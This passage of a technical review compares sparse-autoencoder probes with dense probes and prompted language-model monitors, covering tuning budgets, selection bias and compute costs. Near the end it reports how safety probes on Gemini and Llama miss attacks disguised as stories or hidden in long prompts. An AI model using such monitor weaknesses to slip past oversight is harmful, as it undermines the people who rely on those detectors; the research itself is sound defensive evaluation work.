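For $p=0.1$, that is 1.11 attempts with one rule and 8.2 with twenty. Benchify needed help with only one rule, but resampling would take many attempts there too if the model used regular expressions often. The model also tends to commit to a regular expression several lines before writing it, so one would have to resample whole blocks. This baseline doesn't work when a text search can't identify failures, and the team said it was now looking for such tasks. The case is still good evidence that a dictionary trained without labels can contain a feature useful for controlling a behaviour people care about. It is weak evidence that the feature was the best available way to control it. Benchify had not put the system into production when the team discussed it.

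### Work since 2025

Later methods for removing unwanted cues differ mainly in what replaces the missing labels. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) deletes chosen concept directions from the activations while a model is being fine-tuned, but someone still has to say which directions stand for unwanted concepts. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead identifies the direction from the change that LoRA training makes to the model's weights. It then alters the training updates so that the model doesn't learn the spurious correlation but can still represent the concept. The method needs no labels for the cue and no one to read latents, so it belongs among the baselines for SHIFT. If it holds up on varied tasks, it weakens the claim that almost no other technique has a chance. But when two cues fit the data equally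 well, as in the biographies, a method without labels must rely on an assumption about how the data arose, and the comparison should include cases where that assumption fails.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that deleting SAE latents for a misleading cue worked better than deleting parts of the original model. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background is misleading. Public datasets of this kind include labels for both the cue and the target. A comparison on them counts as label-scarce only if neither method used the cue labels to decide what to delete.

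Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* describes a more common kind of scarcity, in which labels exist but not for the kind of data the probe will be used on. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the online retailer Rakuten to detect personal information in text. It argues that earlier evaluations may have underrated SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and test data much like the training data. This is only partly fair to the studies it cites, since Smith and colleagues tested on disguised prompts that were absent from training, and Kantamneni and colleagues included noisy labels and shifted data. Goodfire reports that SAE probes did best when the training examples were synthetic and the test examples came from real use. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but the set-up is realistic, since companies often can't train on customers' messages. Scoring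 the probes on real messages required labels for some of them, and a learning curve that adds those labels to the training pool a few at a time would show how many a dense probe needs to catch up.

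## Matching tuning effort when probes are compared

Two probes can learn from the same labelled examples but receive different amounts of tuning. Every probe has settings that training does not determine, such as the layer it reads, the strength of the penalty on large weights or the number of latents it uses. A researcher who tries fifty combinations will usually end up with a better probe than one who tries two. A method's tuning budget includes both the number of configurations researchers tried and the effort they spent thinking up better ones. That effort is harder to count, but it changed the result more than once in the study of SAE probes by Kantamneni and colleagues.

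### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some only require detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Harder ones require judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and trained five kinds of baseline on the layer 20 activations at the last token.

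| Baseline | How it classifies | What the settings vary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of the activation | Strength of the penalty on large weights |
| PCA regression | Logistic regression on the main directions of variation | Number of directions |
| Nearest neighbours | A vote among the most similar training examples | Number of neighbours |
| XGBoost | Many small decision trees added together | Number and depth of trees, learning rate and others |
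| Multilayer perceptron | A small neural network | Depth, width, learning rate, weight penalty |

They tried ten settings of each of the five baseline methods, which gave fifty candidates per dataset. The SAE probes used three Gemma Scope dictionaries, of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and took the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes. All six resulting probes were logistic regressions with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Ten penalties for each gave about sixty SAE candidates, so both sides had similar numbers of trials.

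The researchers chose the settings with the highest AUROC on validation data. With more than 128 labelled examples, they set aside a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation.

The researchers call their main comparison the "quiver of arrows", where the quiver is the set of tuned methods a practitioner can choose from. The comparison measures the toolkit gain defined earlier. They pick the method with the highest validation AUROC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and average the difference in test AUROC over datasets.

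### Four difficult conditions

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The researchers had expected no gain, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. They hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would help where a dense probe is hard to learn, so they made the conditions worse in four ways.

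| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver | No gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0% to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse |
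| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, with 300 altered test examples each | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Usually worse |

The quiver needs validation data that resembles the test data. Under label noise, the validation labels are noisy too, and under distribution shift, the validation examples come from the old distribution. The researchers reasoned that a practitioner would then fall back on whatever had worked best elsewhere, so they compared one probe of each kind directly. The last two rows are therefore evidence about replacing a dense probe with an SAE probe, not about adding an SAE probe to the quiver.

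Validation often picked SAE probes, on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. But with very few examples, many methods had a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE. How often a method is chosen is therefore poor evidence that it helps.

The eight shifted datasets included harder versions of a grammar task and an entailment task, three phrase-detection tasks with the test texts in another language, and three tasks about historical figures with altered names or cartoon characters. One latent detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones. Of the researchers' translations of the phrase, the English one activated this latent most and the French one didn't activate it at all. The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks, then dropped the least relevant.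 This raised the shifted score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. They attribute most of the drop to the latents themselves not generalising, and only a little to irrelevant latents.

The team repeated all but the distribution-shift experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different group, and again found no average gain.

### Pooling over tokens

A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model having carried the relevant information to the end of the text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) and fitted a logistic regression to these values to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. On synthetic test sets, these classifiers matched or beat probes on raw activations. The advantage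 was larger on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. On a dataset labelled "human", reading the last token worked better than pooling. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried max-pooling on a sample of their own datasets. SAE probes that read the last token had beaten the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and with max-pooled latents they won on 19.6%. This ninefold increase would have been misleading to report on its own, because the SAE probes now used the whole text while the baseline still used one token.

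Max-pooling can help a probe on latents and not one on raw activations, even though applying it to both looks like equal treatment. Bricken and colleagues had included max-pooled raw activations as a baseline, but that baseline works poorly. A latent is supposed to stand for one concept, so its maximum over a text indicates roughly whether the concept came up. A single dimension of a raw activation usually mixes many concepts, and its maximum may come from a token that has nothing to do with the task.

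Kantamneni and colleagues instead built a pooling step that suits activations, modelled on the attention mechanism inside language models:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(x_t\cdot q)}{\sum_{s}\exp(x_s\cdot q)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $v$ is a list of weights like those of an ordinary probe. A second list, $q$, determines how much each token counts. The shares $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. For example, if $x_t \cdot q$ is 0, 0 and 3 for the tokens of a three-token text, the shares are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the score depends mostly on the third token. Training fits $q$ and $v$ together, so the probe learns both which tokens matter and what to measure at each one.

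When the researchers let each side choose between last-token and pooled versions by validation score, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. They describe the sample as 60 random datasets, but their table of results has 46 rows, and the three percentages are exactly what 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 would give. The percentages therefore depend on only a handful of datasets and are imprecise. Still, results on individual tasks show what a missing baseline could hide. For deciding whether a New York place name was in Manhattan, the last-token baseline scored 0.780, a pooled SAE probe 0.805 and the attention probe 0.872. For detecting happiness in tweets, the pooled SAE probe scored 0.853 and the attention probe 0.851, both well above the last-token baseline's 0.787.

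Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. It is unknown whether it would have removed the SAE probes' advantage, because Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the dataset. The task may be one of the few on which SAE probes win. Bricken and colleagues had also trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which may be why their latents worked on translated prompts when the "living room" latent did not. The extra training is a legitimate advantage, but it is also tuning, because it adapted the dictionary to the task in a way that a general-purpose SAE would not have been.

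### A second positive result

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported an advantage for SAE probes on models from the same family, with SAEs from the same public collection. They summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression on all the latents in the dictionary. Their tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. On toxicity, the SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations.

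Gallifant and colleagues tried more configurations for the probes on latents than for the activation probe. For each model, they studied three layers, two dictionary sizes, three pooling rules, and versions with and without the conversion to 0 and 1, for up to 36 combinations. The activation probe always read the last token, so only its layer could vary. The researchers also preferred the full set of latents for its "superior peak performance" in tests of transfer between languages, though they acknowledge that a few latents chosen by mean difference had a higher average score and varied less. Trying more configurations is likely to raise the peak score by luck alone.

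Kantamneni and colleagues object that Gallifant and colleagues compared pooled SAE probes only with single-token baselines, and conclude that "equivalent effort should be put into optimizing baselines". They also found that converting pooled latents to 0 and 1 made their SAE probes worse. However, they max-pooled the latents and kept 128, whereas Gallifant and colleagues summed them and kept them all, so this wasn't an exact replication. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. Attributing the disagreement to the baselines would require both studies to use the same model, data, latent selection and classifier. A simple first step would be to run the attention probe on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks, which use public datasets.

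### Win rates and the earlier post

Before the 113-dataset study, its two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes. Their post *SAE Probing* (2024), written after a two-week research sprint, compared SAE probes with the same five kinds of baseline on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes won 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With heavily corrupted labels, they won on more than 60% of datasets. The post recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to the toolkit, but a note now at the top withdraws that recommendation and refers readers to the paper.

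The baselines in the post weren't weak. The researchers picked the best of the five by test score, which gave the baselines an unfair advantage, though in the label-noise experiments they used only logistic regression. The win rate was part of the problem. A second copy of the baseline, trained on a different random sample, would beat the first about half the time and add nothing to the toolkit. A method that wins 35% of the time helps only someone who can tell in advance when it will win. The post also reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples.

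The quiver approach relies on validation data to identify the datasets where SAE probes win. When training data was scarce, the gain from SAE probes disappeared under this approach, probably because validation scores from twenty or thirty labels are too noisy to show which datasets suit an SAE. For label noise, the result changed when the sizes of the wins and losses were averaged over a larger set of datasets. SAE probes still beat logistic regression on many individual datasets, but their average was lower.

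### Mislabelled sentences and other faults in the data

The researchers were most hopeful about using latents to find faults in datasets. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, and a single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. That latent was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the latent had revealed a flaw in the dataset. To test whether an ordinary probe could have revealed it, the team ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens it scored highest, which were also punctuation.

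They concluded that the plain probe could do the job, but that SAEs made it easier because public websites already show what each latent responds to. A probe also gives only one direction, which may blend several cues, whereas latents can be inspected separately. The baseline might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest cue. In three news-topic datasets, for example, the same latent reached an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by tracking text length. No one has tested how many of a dataset's known flaws each method finds in a fixed time, so the practical advantage of latents here is plausible but unmeasured.

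A latent kept an advantage only on CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists marked as grammatically acceptable or not. The latent came from the largest SAE and was active on ungrammatical text. Many sentences where its activation conflicted with the labels did look wrong, such as "He will can go", which CoLA lists as acceptable. Logistic regression found similar sentences. To check the labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check with linguistics students found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been stricter than people. The models' judgments also depended on the wording of the prompt.

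All the classifiers were trained on the original labels, and all were about equally accurate when scored against the corrected ones. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best, the 128-latent probe came second and logistic regression was far behind. In the 2024 post, the researchers attribute this to a single latent having too little flexibility to fit the wrong labels.

Together, these two results imply that the latent is less accurate than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latent gets 60% of the mislabelled sentences right and logistic regression gets 30%. The mislabelled sentences are a quarter of the total, so the latent gains $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$ in overall accuracy. If the two are equally accurate overall, the latent must lose 0.075 on the other three quarters, which makes it 10 percentage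 points less accurate on them. The latent is therefore useful for finding suspicious labels, because someone can check the sentences it flags, but it isn't a better grammar classifier.

### One layer for every task

The study used layer 20 for all 113 datasets because the baselines did best there on average. One reader objected that this handicaps SAE probes. A model may represent a concept with one or two latents at layer 12 and spread it over many weakly related ones at layer 20. A dense probe can still combine thousands of weak signals at the wrong layer, but a probe limited to 16 latents cannot. The reader proposed including each method at a range of layers in the quiver. One of the researchers agreed that using layer 20 throughout could favour the baselines somewhat, but expected the difference to be small.

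The objection is sound, since the researchers tuned the layer for one method and then used the same layer for the other. Nobody seems to have settled how much this affects the results. Gallifant and colleagues found that middle layers typically scored only slightly better than early or late ones, which is weak evidence that the effect is small. But they averaged over tasks, and the objection is about particular tasks that suit particular layers.

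Other choices favoured the SAEs. The team chose the dictionaries and the number of latents after looking at test AUROC in standard conditions, and they acknowledge that this leaked a little test data. Neither side's advantage looks large enough to produce the overall result, but both came from settings that the researchers fixed before the quiver test and so did not count as tuning.

### The best of many noisy scores

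Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that are in fact equally good, each with a true AUROC of 0.90. Every validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, about what one gets from validating on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The researcher reports the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of $n$ scores is

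$$0.90 + 0.03\,m_n, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $z$. The number $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws.

| Settings tried | $m_n$ | Apparent gain when all settings are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 |
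| 50 | 2.25 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 |

If the errors in their validation scores are independent, the best of 50 settings looks about 0.07 better than it is. A team that tries 50 settings of an SAE probe and 5 of a baseline, then compares the best scores, therefore gives the SAE probe a lead of 0.03 even if the two probes are equally good. In practice the bias is smaller, because settings scored on the same validation examples share much of their error. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the apparent gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

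Scoring the chosen setting on separate test data removes the inflation, since the lucky setting's test score averages 0.90 again, but it doesn't prevent bad choices. Suppose a quiver contains one baseline with a true AUROC of 0.90, and a researcher adds six SAE probes with a true AUROC of 0.88. With independent errors of 0.03, the best of the six will have an average validation score of about 0.918, so the researcher will more often than not pick an SAE probe and lose 0.02 in AUROC. This may be why adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average in standard conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues recognise that adding many probes can hurt the SAE side in this way, but they answer that the best SAE probe also lost to the baseline in a direct comparison without the quiver.

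### Scores as a function of the tuning budget

Even without noise, a ranking can depend on how many settings the researchers tried. Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best validation score they would expect for every budget up to the one they used. This takes no extra experiments. Suppose someone has tried $B$ randomly drawn settings and sorted their scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_B$. The chance that a random setting scores no higher than $v_i$ is about $i/B$. The chance that all $n$ of them do is $(i/B)^n$, so the expected best score after $n$ trials is

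$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right].$$

With four invented scores of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.92, the estimated expected best score for one trial is their average, 0.86. For two trials, the scores are weighted by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 0.885. For four trials, it is about 0.905.

The estimate is somewhat too low because the formula allows the same setting to come up twice. Averaging the best score over every pair of different settings gives 0.893 for two trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) analyse such estimators, and the second proves that one alternative has an even larger bias. The choice of estimator matters most when the budget is close to the number of trials run.

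Dodge and colleagues compared a logistic regression on word counts with a small neural network on sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. The logistic regression had the higher expected score when up to about 10 settings were tried, and the network had the higher score beyond that. When they compared three ways of representing words, the best one changed twice as tuning time grew from under two hours to ten days. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported everything needed to judge such comparisons.

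Logistic regression on activations would often improve quickly over the first few tuning trials and then level off, because the regularization penalty is nearly its only setting. SAE probes add the dictionary's width and sparsity, the number of latents and the pooling rule, so they may keep improving for longer. Giving each method fifty trials could therefore leave logistic regression fully tuned and the SAE probe undertuned.

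The formula describes validation scores, so its curve includes selection bias and would rise with more trials even if every setting were equally good. It also assumes independent random draws from a fixed list of possibilities. Kantamneni and colleagues added a new option, attention pooling, that no number of trials with a last-token probe would have found.

### Rules for equal effort

- Publish the number of configurations tried for each method, including those abandoned early. Choices that look like data handling count too. Bricken and colleagues found that marking the speakers' turns in the same format during SAE and classifier training made a considerable difference to their SAE classifiers.
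- Tune each method until its curve of expected best scores is nearly flat, instead of stopping both at the same number of trials. If that takes too long, report the curves and state the budget at which the ranking changes.
- Let each method choose its own layer and pooling rule on the same validation data. A rule that suits latents may not suit activations.
- When a new idea improves one method, spend a similar amount of time looking for its counterpart in the other. It may be a different operation, as max-pooling and attention pooling were.
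- Use the test data once, after all the choices. If the validation data can't represent the test data, as with label noise or distribution shift, fix the choice beforehand from results on other datasets.
- Report the average change in test score alongside any win rate, and state how ties were broken.
- Release the data and the code for the baselines, so that someone who expects the baseline to win can tune it further.
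- If effort can't be equal, give less of it to the method whose victory would support the claim. As with labels, a win counts for more when the losing method had the advantage.

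## Counting compute, including the shared cost of training a sparse autoencoder

Even with equal labels and equal tuning, an SAE probe takes far more compute than a dense probe, because someone must first train the SAE on billions of tokens, whereas a dense probe needs no training beyond the task itself. How much this counts against the SAE depends on how many tasks use it and who supplies the compute to train it.

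### When each cost falls due

The table separates the costs of a detection task by how often someone has to pay them.

| Cost | How often | SAE probe | Dense probe | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | once per model and layer | yes | no | no |
| Storing activations | while training | for billions of tokens | for the labelled texts | no |
| Labelling latents | once per dictionary | if someone will read the labels | no | no |
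| Collecting labelled examples | once per task | yes | yes | to test or revise the prompt |
| Fitting | once per task | yes | yes | writing the prompt |
| Running the detector | every query | a few weights per token | a few weights per token | a full pass through a second model |

Training SAEs can take far more storage than training probes. In *Gemma Scope*, which describes how Google DeepMind trained its public SAEs for Gemma 2, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that eight billion activations from a single place in the 9B model took up about 100 TiB (a TiB is slightly more than a trillion bytes). For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) stored all their datasets and cached activations in 414 GB, for less than $10 a month.

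Compute counts should include failed runs too. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on compute for their whole project, including failed experiments and debugging. Debugging was most expensive for the fine-tuned language models that served as baselines. Fitting the final version of a probe took at most two hours on one GPU.

### The break-even point

Let $C$ be the one-off cost of an SAE, $m$ the further cost of each task and $N$ the number of tasks. The amortised cost per task is

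$$\frac{C}{N} + m.$$

A rival with no one-off cost pays $b$ per task. The SAE costs less in total when $C + Nm < Nb$, which means

$$N > \frac{C}{b-m} \quad \text{if } b > m.$$

With invented prices of $C = \$1{,}000$ to train the SAE, $m = \$5$ per task to use it and $b = \$25$ per task for the rival method, the SAE breaks even at 50 tasks. At ten tasks, it costs \$105 per task. If the rival has a one-off cost of its own, such as a pipeline for collecting activations, the break-even calculation uses $C$ minus that cost.

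If $b$ is not larger than $m$, there is no break-even point, because more tasks bring the SAE's average compute per task down towards $m$ but never below $b$. This is normally the case when an SAE probe is compared with a dense probe on the same labelled examples. Both need the labels and a short fit, but the SAE probe also has to compute latents and choose among them, so $m$ is at least as large as $b$. Training an SAE is then worthwhile only if it saves something else on each task, such as labels or a person's time, or does the task better.

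### What training the dictionaries takes

According to Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 PiB of stored activations. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15% of what was used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute a larger model used to generate labels for that training. The two figures are compatible if the 9B model took about a third more compute than GPT-3.

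GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications), so 20% is about $6 \times 10^{22}$. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, most of them trained at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000 sets of weights. Each set therefore took about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations on average.

Lieberum and colleagues also give a timing from which one can price a single SAE. With 131,000 latents, one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Most SAEs of that size saw 8 billion tokens, so training took

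$$\frac{8\times 10^9}{4{,}096}\times 0.045\ \text{s} \approx 88{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or about 24 hours on eight chips, which is 195 chip-hours. This leaves out the cost of producing the activations and reading them from disk. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, one such SAE costs $390. Two thousand of them would cost $780,000, which is probably too high for the suite, because most of its SAEs are narrower.

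The SAE training cost counted toward a task could be $390 or several hundred thousand dollars, depending on whether a user needs only one SAE or had to search the whole suite for the right layer. Researchers who tried SAEs at every layer and reported the best should count the cost of training them all, just as they would count every setting they tried in a tuning budget.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations partly to make tuning cheaper, since they wanted to vary the sparsity and retrain at will. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. If they had known the final settings in advance, they could have generated activations during training and stored none.

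The team trained a new suite for Gemma 3, the next family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as before, and more than a trillion trained parameters, but gives no figure for compute. The technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes some ways the team saved compute. They fine-tuned the base models' SAEs for the chat versions and started the multi-layer SAEs from finished single-layer ones. The report still describes comprehensive suites as resource-intensive compared with probing or steering vectors.

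### The price of labels

The rival's cost per task, $b$, consists mostly of labelled examples. In *AxBench*, the 144 synthetic examples per concept cost less than $0.00006 each. That is under a cent per concept, and 16,000 concepts, about as many as a small SAE has latents, cost

$$16{,}000 \times 144 \times \$0.00006 \approx \$138.$$

The real bill would be lower, because half the examples for each concept are negatives, which the researchers shared across concepts. The estimate doesn't include the cost of running the model on the texts or fitting anything. Even so, someone can build a supervised dictionary the size of a small SAE for the price of a few textbooks, and know what each entry means from the start.

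Counting the cost of human labels changes the answer. Suppose a probe needs 144 labels, while an SAE user finds a latent by its description and checks it with 20, and the two detectors work equally well. If a label costs $p$, the SAE breaks even after $C/(124p)$ detectors. The prices of human labels below are invented, as are the SAE costs, which assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Who labels | Price per label | Break-even for one SAE ($390) | Break-even for the suite ($780,000) |
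|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | $0.00006 | 52,000 tasks | 105 million tasks |
| Human annotator | $0.50 | 7 tasks | 12,600 tasks |
| Specialist | $5 | 1 task | 1,260 tasks |

If each task saved only the compute needed to generate synthetic labels, Gemma Scope would need more tasks than it has latents (a little over 30 million) to make up for the compute used to train it. A single SAE would make up for its training compute on the first task if it saved the compute the specialist uses.

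Assuming that both detectors work equally well favors the SAE. In AxBench, SAE latents came close to a probe only with the help of the same 144 labels. If the SAE user also needs those labels, there is no saving, and the last two columns have no finite entries.

Synthetic labels are also cheapest where they are least needed, because a language model that understands a concept well enough to write good examples of it could often detect it if asked. Human labels matter when people don't trust a model's judgment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, which cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled. At the invented price of $5 each, these labels would cost about $9,600, around 25 times the price of the single SAE above. An SAE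 that halved the number of specialist labels needed for the same accuracy would be well worth training, though Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage on average.

Labelling the latents adds a smaller one-off cost. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per description, labelling 30 million latents would cost $30,000. Someone who chooses latents by a numerical rule can skip this step but needs labelled examples.

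### Who should pay for the dictionary

For a researcher who works with Gemma 2 today, $C$ is zero, because Google DeepMind has already trained the sparse autoencoders and the weights are free to download. Lieberum and colleagues released the suite largely because the cost of training one had kept such research out of reach for most people outside industry. The same autoencoder can help with thousands of unrelated questions, many of which nobody had thought of when it was trained, so it would be unfair to charge every user for all of the training compute.

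A laboratory with a new model has to spend the full $C$ itself, because SAEs trained on one model don't fit the activations of the next, as with Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. That compute can be divided only among the tasks people do while the model is still in use. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 and its SAEs in December. In the nine months between, anyone could prompt the model, fine-tune it or train a probe on it. In the discussion of the DeepMind team's negative results on SAEs, a team member told Marks it was unclear whether SAEs are better at generating hypotheses than techniques that don't need a large up-front investment and that people can try on any model as soon as they have access to it.

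Each position is right for a different decision. Someone choosing a tool for an existing model should ignore what others have already spent on training SAEs for it. Someone deciding whether to train SAEs for the next model should count the full training cost, and should estimate $N$ from the number of tasks people actually used the last suite for, which is probably far smaller than the number of latents. A paper that recommends SAEs in general is for both groups, so it should report $C$ and the cost per task separately and let readers supply their own $N$.

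The base model's own training cost is larger still. When every method uses the same model, that cost $B$ appears on both sides:

$$B + C + Nm < B + Nb,$$

and it cancels. Since the model exists for other reasons, there is no need to charge it to a probe or an SAE. It doesn't cancel when one side needs a second model, as a language-model monitor often does. Researchers usually treat that model as free, because it is public and serves many purposes. If they do so, they should treat a public SAE as free as well. The parallel isn't exact, since people would have trained the language model anyway and nobody trains an SAE except to study or control another model. But it is inconsistent to charge an SAE for its pre-training and let a prompted classifier use 70 billion pre-trained parameters at no cost.

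### Cost per query

Once a detector is in use, it has to run on every conversation, which can take more compute than everything done beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language-model monitors for flagging "high-stakes" conversations, those in which a chatbot's answer could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six quite different datasets. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, the model having the conversation.

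They estimated operations per token from the architecture. A model with $n$ parameters uses roughly $2n$ operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds a term that grows with the length of the text, but they judged it small for their texts. Their attention probe, described in the previous section, takes two dot products with an activation of 8,192 numbers.

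| Detector | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B as monitor | 2 billion |
| Llama-3.1-8B as monitor | 16 billion |
| Llama-3.3-70B as monitor | 140 billion |

The probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as fine-tuned or prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the compute. Larger prompted models did better, and the gap mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. When only 1% of harmless conversations could trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

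The million-fold saving assumes that the activations have already been computed. That is reasonable when the probe monitors a model that is already answering the user, but not when someone wants to sort a pile of old documents, because the 70B model must then read them first. The probe used layer 31 of 80, so it would need about 39% of a full pass, or 54 billion operations per token. That is more than three times the compute of the 8B monitor, which is about as accurate as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues state this assumption. They also note that the comparison may overstate the compute the prompted 70B model needs, because they made it read each conversation from the beginning. One could instead append the question to the conversation the model has already processed, though nobody knows how this would affect accuracy.

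An SAE probe can need almost as little compute as a dense probe, depending on the SAE's design. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, each latent has its own threshold, so a probe on 16 latents needs only 16 dot products per token. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on all the others, so the probe has to compute every latent. With 131,000 latents and activations of 3,584 numbers, this takes nearly a billion operations per token, about half as many as running a separate language model with a billion parameters.

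Kramár and colleagues studied the same question for probes that Google put into use. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted Gemini classifiers at detecting cyberattack requests, and found that the probes cost over 10,000 times less. They measured error as a weighted average of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Results varied widely by type of attack. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash, but it missed only 2.4% of a set of publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash.

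Probes that take little compute to run still require one-off work to develop. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs. Prompts of up to a million tokens were especially difficult. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of long attacks. Training on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The researchers instead found designs that worked on long prompts after training only on short ones, which saved compute but took more research effort. A per-query figure doesn't include that effort, though other teams can reuse the designs without repeating it.

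### Drawing the cost and accuracy curve

A single compute ratio such as 10,000 is hard to use because the method that uses less compute also makes different errors. A better summary is a plot with compute per query on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale, error on the vertical axis, and one point per detector. A detector is worth considering only if no other option has a lower error with the same compute or less.

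Combinations of detectors fill in the space between the points. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model. If a fraction $k$ go on, the cost per query is

$$c_{\text{probe}} + k\,c_{\text{LM}},$$

which is almost exactly $k$ times the cost of the language model alone. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that prompts below the lower one count as harmless, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash decides the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large, however, and the researchers warn that most of the points on their curves have overlapping error bars. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8B model matched using it on all of them.

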